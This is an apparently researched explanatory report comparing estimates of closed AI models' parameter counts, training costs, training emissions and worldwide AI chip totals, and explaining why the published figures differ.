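Li starts from the idea that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the year a particular museum opened, and so has to store it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, a different Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If the year could be any of 500, storing the right one takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters. A model that knows more such facts must therefore have more parameters.

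Because nobody can count every fact a model knows, Li asks it 1,400 questions and compares its score with those of open models whose size is public. The questions are split into seven equal-sized tiers by difficulty. An easy one asks for the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest asks which body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into. Many of the hard questions are about little-known computer scientists. Another AI model marks the answers, and the final score is the average of the seven tier scores.

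Scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. In the first version of the paper, Li fitted this line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.147 × log10(parameters in billions) + 0.132

Li estimated a closed model's size by working backwards from its score. For example, o1 scored 65.4%, or 0.654. Subtracting 0.132 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.55. Since 10^3.55 is about 3,500 and the formula counts parameters in billions, the estimate for o1 is about 3.5 trillion parameters.

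Size accounted for 92% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² of 0.917). Because the largest of these models is more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest, the fitted line can explain most of the variation and still miss a given model's size by a factor of three. Li's 90% intervals, which should contain the true size nine times out of ten, ran from about a third of each estimate to three times it. For o1, the interval was 1.2 to 10.3 trillion parameters, which excludes Thompson's estimate of 200 billion.

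Raising a model's score by five percentage points more than doubles its estimated size. For the largest closed models, Li also had to extend the line past the data, because the biggest open models were Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, at about 1 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion.

The test has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, on which newer models score higher without being larger. Li found that among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Scores on Li's own questions rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same line relating score to size can therefore be used for old and new models. Thompson uses GPQA among other tests, and a reader can't tell how the estimates allow for the rise in scores over time.

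### The corrections to Li's method

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two main problems.

The first discrepancy was in the scoring. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative tier scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line relating score to model size. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a much larger model.

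The second problem was the quality of the questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400, or about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a researcher who shared a name with others. Another was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, but its expected answer was out of date because a different mountain is higher according to newer surveys.

Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and for GPT-5 from 4.1 trillion to 1.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open models less well, and its intervals reached a factor of 5.7 in either direction. Sturb and LawrenceC didn't claim that the new estimates were the true sizes. They concluded that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices.

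Li largely agreed, replying that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them before publication. In the same reply, Li tried different penalties for wrong answers, with and without the zero minimum, and fitted the line to either all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters.

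A good fit to the open models doesn't show which of these choices is right. Sturb and LawrenceC found that a quarter-point penalty fitted the open models even better than Li's one-point penalty, but it gave sizes for closed models that seemed too low to them.

Li's revised version, from mid-2026, has no penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models. The fit is about as good as before (R² of 0.910), but the intervals are slightly wider, at a factor of 3.2 either way. As a check, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three.

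Under the new scoring, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. This matters most for Anthropic's models, which often decline when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Li therefore treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

### The estimates compared

The table gives sizes in trillions of parameters, with Li's 90% intervals in brackets. The revised paper doesn't list sizes for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1, so those figures come from applying Li's new formula to their new scores.

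| Model | Thompson | Li, April 2026 | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.07 | 0.63 (0.21–1.9) | 1.0 (0.33–3.3) |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.72 (0.24–2.1) | 0.39 (0.12–1.2) |
| o1 | 0.2 | 3.5 (1.2–10.3) | 1.3 (0.40–4.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 (0.72–6.4) | 2.2 (0.68–6.9) |
| o3 | 0.6 | 3.0 (1.0–8.9) | 2.1 (0.65–6.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 1.2 (0.39–3.4) | 3.0 (0.94–9.6) |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 2.1 (0.72–6.3) | 2.1 (0.64–6.6) |
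| Grok 4 | 3 | 3.2 (1.1–9.4) | 2.0 (0.62–6.3) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 4.1 (1.4–12.1) | 2.0 (0.61–6.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 5.3 (1.8–15.6) | 1.6 (0.50–5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | Not covered | 0.24 (0.07–0.75) |

The revision resolved the conflict over GPT-4o. Li's first interval excluded the 200 billion that Thompson and Erdil give, but the new one includes it. The estimates for GPT-5 are also compatible, though Li's interval is so wide that it would include almost any plausible size.

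For o1, Li's interval still excludes Thompson's figure. Part of the gap may arise because o1 reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, o1 and GPT-4o should have about the same number of parameters, but Li's revised method gives o1 more than three times as many.

Reasoning can greatly change Li's estimates. Li's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 181 billion parameters when the model answered directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasoned first, the largest gain Li found. Across 30 models, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points, enough to increase an estimate by about 40%.

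Li's test first estimated that GPT-4 has 666 billion parameters and, after the revision, implies about 620 billion. Both estimates are about a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil used and that Li's results table also lists. Their intervals barely reach 1.8 trillion, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other.

No single adjustment would reconcile Thompson's and Li's figures. Li's revised estimates are much higher than Thompson's for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but much lower for the Claude models. Thompson suggests that some closed models may store more facts per parameter than open ones, which would make Li's estimates too high. This could explain the gap for GPT-4.1, but not for Claude Opus 4.8, where Li's estimate is the lower one. Li's estimates for the Opus line fall with each release after 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models.

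Thompson's page, last updated in June 2026, has a table of recent models on which the two methods agree. The table includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Grok-3 and Grok 4 but omits o1 and GPT-4o, and it uses Li's original figures. Thompson's estimate of 5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 was close to Li's original 5.3 trillion but is about three times Li's revised estimate. Thompson says this kind of agreement is a factor in the confidence grades in the paid table, so any grades still based on Li's original figures may be too high.

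### Whether the sizes fit the compute estimates

Epoch AI's training compute estimates for some of these models provide another check on the estimated sizes. GPT-4o is the only closed model for which Thompson's page on the method gives both a parameter count (200 billion) and a token count (20 trillion). If GPT-4o uses all its parameters for every token, the usual formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, based on test scores, is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

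These two figures differ by only a factor of 1.6. Epoch AI's score-based method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute, so there is no real conflict. But the match depends on what share of its parameters GPT-4o uses for each token. If it uses only a quarter, Thompson's numbers give 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate.

Thompson's token counts also depend on the parameter counts. Thompson multiplies a model's estimated size by a typical number of tokens per parameter, then adjusts the result using other evidence. Without that adjustment, doubling the estimated size would double the tokens and quadruple the implied compute. The ratio is uncertain, since developers have used anything from about 2 tokens per parameter in 2020 to 80,000 for one small model in 2026.

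For models without a token count, the formula can be solved for tokens. The next table shows how many tokens each model would have processed if Epoch AI's compute estimate and the parameter count were both right. The parameter counts are Thompson's, except for GPT-4's, which is the figure Erdil used.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens if all parameters are active | Tokens if a tenth are active |
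|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 trillion | 19 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 32 trillion | 320 trillion |
| GPT-4.5 | 4.5 trillion | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.4 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.2 trillion | 42 trillion |
| Grok-3 | 3 trillion | 4.6 × 10^26 | 26 trillion | 260 trillion |

If about a tenth of their parameters are active, as is common in mixture-of-experts models, the size and compute estimates for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 imply that they were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which is typical of leading models. If all their parameters were active, the estimates would imply surprisingly little training text, and either the size estimates would be too high or the compute estimates too low.

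Epoch AI's estimate of Grok-3's training compute looks high for a model with 3 trillion parameters, the size xAI has disclosed. The estimate could be right if Grok-3 uses most of those parameters for every token, which would make it very expensive to run, or if it was trained on far more text than other models. Otherwise, the estimate is too high.

The quality of the compute figures varies too. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 figure on training hardware and time, and its GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 figures on test scores. It calls its Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In Epoch AI's main database, the label "Speculative" means the true value could be up to 30 times higher or lower.

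Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives no compute estimate for o1, because reasoning models may turn training compute into test scores differently. Epoch AI judges only that o1 was probably above the threshold. The list doesn't include GPT-5, which came out after the newest models on it.

### How often the estimates have been right

The best evidence for Thompson's estimates comes from the Grok family. By July 2025 Thompson had estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each had 3 trillion parameters. In November 2025 Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said that both were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model.

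Thompson's correct estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4 count as one success. Thompson gave Grok 4 the same size as Grok-3 because xAI had said it was the same model with further training, so if the first estimate was right, the second almost certainly was too.

A single exact match could also be partly luck. Someone who knew only that Grok-3 had between 1 and 5 trillion parameters, and picked a whole number of trillions at random, would be right one time in five. Thompson says the result supports the method, especially the use of chip supply, prices and comparisons with open models. But since some entries draw on private information, an outsider can't tell how much of a correct estimate came from public evidence.

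Thompson's page doesn't list any estimates that proved wrong. The public table gives current figures, so a wrong estimate could disappear once a developer disclosed the real size. Working out a success rate would require comparing old copies of the table with every later disclosure.

The *Models Table* estimate of 70 billion parameters for GPT-4 Turbo looks doubtful. The table lists GPT-4o as nearly three times as large, yet Erdil reported that OpenAI charged three times as much for GPT-4 Turbo's output as for GPT-4o's and served it at about half the speed. GPT-4o could still be the larger model if it uses only a small share of its parameters at a time, but Li's test also puts GPT-4 Turbo far above 70 billion.

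Li's first version estimated 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and 3.2 trillion for Grok 4. The Grok 4 estimate is close to the disclosed size, but that size is the same for both models, so the two estimates should have matched. The revised estimates nearly match, at 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, but both are about a third too low. Li published these estimates after Musk's statement, so they weren't predictions, although Li didn't use either model to fit the line.

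Li's method is easier to check than Thompson's because Li also reports results for open models. The table below shows some accurate estimates and some of the least accurate ones from the revised version.

| Model | Actual parameters | Li's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 642 billion | Almost none |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 402 billion | 333 billion | 1.2 times too low |
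| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai), reasoning | 358 billion | 1.1 trillion | 3 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 1.4 times too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering directly | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion | 9 times too low |
| MiniMax-M1, reasoning | 456 billion | 16 billion | 28 times too low |

MiniMax-M1 failed a third of even the easiest questions, so something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered its score. The overestimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is harder to dismiss, and it shows that Li's figures aren't always lower bounds, since a model can store far more knowledge than others of its size.

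Li may also have overestimated the size of Tencent's Hy3 preview. Li treats the size as undisclosed and estimates 1.4 trillion parameters, with an interval that starts at 433 billion. The Models Table lists 295 billion, which is specific enough that it probably came from Tencent. Li's estimate for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, also 1.4 trillion, is much closer to the table's figure of 1.02 trillion.

The fit is also weaker among mixture-of-experts models, which many people believe the leading closed models are. Total parameters account for 67% of the variation in their scores, compared with 91% for all the open models. Li tried fitting the line to mixture-of-experts models alone, but this didn't improve the estimates for models of known size.

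Li's intervals may be too narrow for closed models. Before fitting the line, Li removed open models that refused too many questions or that later training had damaged, so the intervals reflect the method's typical error only for models without those problems. Li could spot such a problem in an open model by comparing the estimate with the published size. A closed model has no published size to check against, so a low score could mean that the model is small, or that it is large and often declines to answer.

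## Why do training cost and emissions figures differ for the same model?

Published cost figures for GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they cover different things. The lowest includes only electricity and the value the chips lost during training, while the highest is the price of buying all the hardware. The two main estimates of Grok 4's emissions differ by a factor of two because they use different assumptions about electricity, although both seem to start from the same amount of chip time.

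### Renting or owning the chips

The two usual ways to price a training run both start from chip-hours and differ in the price of each hour.

The rental method uses what a cloud company would charge. For its 2024 report, Stanford HAI used the price with a three-year commitment from around the time training began. This gave $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The 2025 edition has $79 million and $192 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. The increase is probably due to a new inflation adjustment.

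The amortized method estimates what the run costs someone who owns the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Find the price of a chip, including its share of the server and the network. If only the price of a bare chip is known, they multiply it by about 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network.
2. Reduce that price for the hardware's age when training starts. They assume it loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips do more work for the same money.
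3. Charge the training run for the value lost while it lasted. If a chip and its share of the equipment are worth $30,000 at the start, this comes to about $1.10 an hour.
4. Add the cost of electricity, which averages 9% of the total.

Epoch AI now uses this method in its database, which puts Llama 2-70B at $1.1 million in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Rental method | Amortized method | Rental ÷ amortized |
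|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $78 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | $30 million | 6.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | $3.9 million | $1.1 million | 3.6 |
| Grok 4 | $490 million | $490 million | 1.0 |

Cottier and Rahman led the work on both the Stanford HAI and Epoch AI figures in the first two rows, so the difference isn't a dispute between the two organizations. They prefer the amortized method for the largest models. Big developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, so public rental prices tend to overstate what they pay. Cottier and colleagues found that the rental method gave results about twice as high on average.

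The gap is much larger for Gemini Ultra because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs. Google rents these out but has never sold them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated one by averaging a low figure based on manufacturing cost and a high figure based on the price of comparable chips from other companies. Google avoids most of the profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay, which lowers the amortized cost but not the rental price. Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 by rental prices, but a quarter less by the amortized method.

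For Llama 2-70B, part of the gap may come from different counts of chip-hours. If Stanford HAI used the model's own 1.72 million chip-hours, it assumed a price of $2.29 an hour, compared with $0.64 in Epoch AI's figure. If it mistakenly used the Llama 2 family's 3.3 million, it assumed $1.19 an hour, and the two prices would differ by close to the usual factor of two.

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's training cost from the price of renting the chips and from the cost of owning and powering them, and got the same answer. It assumed that an H100 rents for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, which was about the combined cost of ownership and electricity. This agreement isn't evidence that the total is right, because both calculations use the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI based that estimate largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

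Rental prices can also differ greatly between estimates. The 2025 AI Index put the cost of training Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million, according to Visual Capitalist. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, so this works out at $5.50 per chip-hour. At the price Epoch AI used for Grok 4, the same run would have cost about $60 million. Based on the two published totals, Grok 4 appears to have cost about three times as much to train as Llama 3.1-405B, although it took eight times as many chip-hours.

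Mixing estimates from different methods also distorts trends. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses only Epoch AI's data and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Comparing Stanford HAI's figure of $78 million for GPT-4 with Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4 would suggest only about a sixfold increase.

### What a company's total includes

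Both methods cover only the final training run. Developers also pay for earlier experiments and failed attempts, and for researchers and engineers throughout. Stanford HAI reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the training cost of GPT-4 at over $100 million, but does not specify which of these expenses he included.

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: hardware value used up, plus electricity | $40 million |
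| Final run: rental price of the chips | $78 million |
| Hardware value used up in the final run and all experiments | $90 million |
| Altman's statement, coverage unknown | Over $100 million |
| The same hardware value, plus staff and electricity | About $140–190 million |
| A forum post's estimate from company spending | $500 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $800 million |

The $40 million, $90 million and $800 million figures come from Cottier and colleagues. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, to account for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They based this range on three older language models and on Meta's general use of its computers, so it is only a rough guide to OpenAI.

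They estimated staff costs from the 284 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, assuming that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model and cost the company about $330,000 a year, including shares. For the four models they studied this way, staff made up 29–49% of the total and hardware 47–64%. Dividing GPT-4's $90 million by the hardware percentages gives the $140–190 million in the table. Leaving out employees' shares, whose value is hard to judge at a young company, would reduce staff to at most a third of the total.

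Altman's statement fits this wider total well. It could also describe the final run alone, if OpenAI paid more for its chips than Stanford HAI assumed. Even the wider total leaves out the data centre building, the people who operate it and any payments for training data.

The $500 million estimate comes from *Report on Frontier Model Training*, a forum post based partly on leaked claims that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. The estimate is probably too high for GPT-4 alone, because a company's yearly spending also pays for its other models and for serving customers.

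The $800 million is 20 times the amortized cost because the owner can keep using the hardware after training ends. It is the right figure for estimating how much money a new competitor would need up front, but not what one model cost.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek is one of the few developers that have published a training cost. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure is therefore an estimate by the rental method rather than a record of what DeepSeek spent.

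The chip-hours cover the model's full training, including the stages after pre-training. DeepSeek's report says the cost leaves out earlier research and experiments. The cost also excludes staff. If the range Cottier and colleagues used for experiments also holds for DeepSeek, the compute for the whole project would have cost $7 million to $22 million at the same rental price.

Comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with Altman's "over $100 million" is unreliable, because Altman's figure may include expenses that DeepSeek left out. The AI Index figure for Llama 3.1-405B is a better comparison, since both cover training at rental prices, but it still exaggerates DeepSeek's advantage. The published costs differ by a factor of 30, while the chip-hours differ by a factor of 11. The rest of the cost gap comes from pricing DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 and Meta's at $5.50. DeepSeek's H800 chip is a version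 of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the two companies' chip-hours are roughly comparable.

### Two emissions estimates for Grok 4

Stanford HAI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that weights each greenhouse gas by how much it warms the climate. Epoch AI estimates about 154,000 tons, 2.1 times as much.

Stanford HAI used an online calculator introduced in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste and colleagues, 2019). The user enters the type of chip, the hours it ran and the location. The calculator estimates the electricity used and multiplies it by the local power grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. Stanford HAI used Nvidia's older A100 in place of the H100. The A100 has a maximum power of 0.4 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100.

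Stanford HAI doesn't show its working for Grok 4, but the inputs in the middle column below reproduce its result exactly.

| Input | Stanford HAI (reconstructed) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Maximum power per chip | 0.4 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Servers and network | Not counted | × 2.03 |
| Cooling and power conversion | Not counted | × 1.2 |
| Average power compared with maximum | Assumed equal | × 0.75 |
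| Electricity used | 98 GWh | 310 GWh |
| CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour | 0.74 kg | 0.49 kg |
| Emissions | 72,816 tons | 154,000 tons |

With the same power and grid figures, the reconstruction also gives the 59,200 tons that Stanford HAI reports for Grok 3, if training took exactly 200 million chip-hours.

If the reconstruction is right, training time explains none of the gap. Epoch AI assumes 3.2 times as much electricity as Stanford HAI, because it uses the correct chip and counts the equipment around it. Stanford HAI assumes about 50% more emissions per kilowatt-hour, which narrows the gap between the two estimates. With Epoch AI's figure for emissions per kilowatt-hour, Stanford HAI's estimate would fall to about 48,000 tons.

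The two organisations also assumed different sources of electricity. Epoch AI used a figure for natural gas, because xAI appears to have powered its Memphis data centre mainly with mobile gas turbines while it trained Grok 4. The only place in the calculator's published table that matches Stanford HAI's 0.74 kg is Des Moines, Iowa, at 736.6 grams. It is unclear why Stanford HAI would have used Iowa's figure for a data centre in Tennessee. The Iowa figure also comes from a source published in 2011, and the state has since built a lot of wind power.

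Epoch AI's estimate is the better of the two because it is based on the chip and fuel that xAI used. It could still be too low if the mobile turbines burned more gas per kilowatt-hour than the average gas plant. Both figures would be wrong if xAI used many more or fewer chip-hours than Epoch AI estimated.

### Location and comparisons between models

Location also affects the estimates for the other models in Stanford HAI's chart. Stanford HAI chose each model's region based on where its development team was, but developers often train models far from their offices. The calculator's table lists 240.6 grams per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft's San Francisco region, about a third of the figure for Des Moines.

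Stanford HAI seems to have used the San Francisco emissions figure, 0.24 kg per kilowatt-hour, for GPT-4. According to widely repeated but unconfirmed reports, OpenAI trained the model on 25,000 A100 chips for about 90 days. At 0.4 kW per chip, that comes to 5,184 tons, the same total Stanford HAI reports. The Des Moines figure would have given about 16,000 tons.

Stanford HAI puts emissions from training DeepSeek-V3 at 597 tons, less than a hundredth of its figure for Grok 4. Most of this difference is real, because Grok 4 took about 88 times as many chip-hours. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because Stanford HAI assumed lower emissions per chip-hour for DeepSeek-V3. If it again assumed 0.4 kW per chip, it must have used about 0.54 kg per kilowatt-hour for DeepSeek, less than the 0.68 kg in the calculator's table for Beijing. It would then have treated DeepSeek's electricity in China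 as cleaner than xAI's in the United States.

DeepSeek's emissions total is probably too low for the same reason as Grok 4's. Using Epoch AI's assumptions about chips, servers and cooling would roughly triple it, to about 1,900 tons.

Everyday comparisons can widen the gap between emissions estimates when sources use different baselines. Stanford HAI puts the average American's yearly emissions at 18.08 tons, while Epoch AI uses 14.3. Training Grok 4 emitted as much as about 4,000 Americans do in a year by Stanford HAI's numbers, and nearly 11,000 by Epoch AI's.

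## How many AI chips exist, and how do trackers count them?

Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Two totals published earlier in 2026 were lower, at "more than 15 million" and 17.1 million. All three come from the same dataset and differ mainly because of an unfinished quarter, a missing company and new estimates for Google's and Amazon's chips.

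### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how staff work from the evidence available for each one.

| Chip designer | Main evidence | Data begins |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue, divided by estimated prices | 2022 |
| Google | Spending with its supplier Broadcom, divided by estimated prices | Late 2022 |
| AMD | Estimated AI chip revenue, divided by estimated prices | 2024 |
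| Amazon | A company statement about its Trainium2 chip | 2024 |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' counts | 2024 |
| Cambricon | Sales and revenue in its annual report | 2024 |

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. The tracker's staff divide this among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divide each model's revenue by its average price. For example, they attribute about $126 billion to the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), excluding versions made for China. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

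Google doesn't publish how much it spends on its own chips, called TPUs, or the price it pays for each one. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion in AI chip and networking revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of that to TPUs. Epoch estimates the price by adding up the cost of a TPU's parts and assembly, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $2,500. Epoch estimates a price of $12,000 for the TPU v7, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

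Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Epoch AI's staff are most confident in their Nvidia figures and least confident in their Amazon figures, which have no intervals.

### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100s, Amazon's Trainium2 as 0.67 and Nvidia's newer B200 as 2.5.

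Chinese company Cambricon's Siyuan 590 shows how much the number format can matter. Cambricon sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Staff estimate from its revenue that 7,204 were small chips for use outside data centres, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s. Public reports give this chip's speed as 512 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 345 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

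- With 8-bit speeds, 110,232 × 512 ÷ 1,979 = about 28,500 H100-equivalents.
- With 16-bit speeds, 110,232 × 345 ÷ 990 = about 38,400 H100-equivalents.

The second result is 35% higher. Epoch AI says the format usually makes no difference, because most chips run twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits. The Siyuan 590's reported speeds don't follow this pattern, so one of them may be wrong.

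For some chips, memory matters more than number format. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it can move data in and out of memory quickly. Each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the nearly 1.5 million sold add only about 224,000 H100-equivalents to the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may still be better than an H100 at running finished models. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to its *AI chips*.

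### Why the published totals differ

Epoch AI released the dataset on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents probably ran only to September 2025. In the late-January version, the September total is 16.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) says staff had by then raised their estimate of Google's computing capacity by 36%, because they thought Google had switched to newer TPUs sooner than they had assumed. Without that change, the September total would have been about 15.8 million.

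The AI Index's figure of 17.1 million is for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the data for that quarter was incomplete. Epoch AI's sales data ends on 26 October for Nvidia and 2 November for Google, and has no entry for AMD after September. Stanford HAI notes the year each company's data begins, but not that the last quarter is incomplete.

The final total also seems to leave out AMD. The figures for Nvidia (11.38 million), Google (3.10 million), Amazon (1.88 million) and Huawei (0.71 million) add up to the 17.07 million in the chart. The September total included AMD's 1.02 million chips, which still existed in December. The AI Index's total for chip power does include them.

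Adding AMD's chips back and including estimated sales for the rest of the quarter brings the total close to the later figure of 20 million. The table is a reconstruction that assumes Nvidia and Google kept selling at their October rate and AMD's sales matched those of its previous quarter.

| Step | Change, in millions of H100-equivalents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index total for the end of 2025 | – | 17.1 |
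| Restore AMD's sales up to September | +1.0 | 18.1 |
| Complete the last quarter | +2.6 | 20.7 |
| Use the later, lower count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips | −0.7 | 19.9 |

The close match is partly luck. Sales were growing, so they were probably higher in the rest of the quarter than assumed in the table, and staff may have changed other estimates too. Two of Epoch AI's datasets also disagreed for a time. Its data on who owns AI chips counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which made that total about 1 million too high until staff corrected it on 15 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

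Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a similar figure, "roughly 20 million AI chips" by late 2025, but this counts physical chips. The late-January data contained about 20.7 million chips, with the computing power of 18.1 million H100s. The two numbers are close only because the many older, weaker chips happened to offset the newer, more powerful ones.

None of these totals covers every company. Epoch AI leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, and thinks all the missing chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk lists eight smaller Chinese companies that are missing from the dataset, including Alibaba's chip business. Their sales add up to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the world total.

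Epoch AI doesn't subtract broken or retired chips from its total. This makes little difference so far, because sales have grown quickly. Chips sold before 2024 amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the data, so even if all of them had been scrapped, the total would fall by only 8%.

Staff try to count chips that customers have received, whether or not anyone has switched them on. The count includes chips waiting for a data centre to be finished, but not chips in Nvidia's warehouse. The number of chips running at any time must be lower than the total sold, though the dataset doesn't show by how much.

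### Comparing the estimates with other counts

Companies and outside analysts have published counts for some of the same chips. Epoch AI's figures in the table come from the late-January data unless marked otherwise.

| Chips | Epoch AI | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million | 4 million, from Nvidia |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, excluding China | 2.5 million | 3 million, from Nvidia |
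| Nvidia H20, 2024 | 0.96 million | About 1 million, from analysts |
| Amazon Trainium2, 2024–2025 | 2.5 million, later 1.4 million | 1.4 million, from Amazon |
| All Amazon AI chips, 2024 | 1.5 million, later 0.5–1.3 million | 1.3 million, from a market research firm |
| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | 0.8 million | 0.2–0.8 million, from analysts and the US government |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, but he counted the two pieces of silicon inside each chip separately. Corrected for this, Nvidia's two figures imply about 11.6 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's imply about 10.7 million.

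The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI, its staff fixed an error in their code in January that had overstated prices and so understated sales. The corrected estimate was higher than the number of Hopper chips Nvidia said it had sold, so staff raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back close to where it was before the fix. The H20 comparison isn't fully independent either, because staff used the analysts' report of 1 million chips and $12 billion in revenue when choosing a price.

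The clearest case of a wrong estimate is the one for Amazon. According to a note in the January data, staff were "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips. In February, Amazon said the number was 1.4 million.

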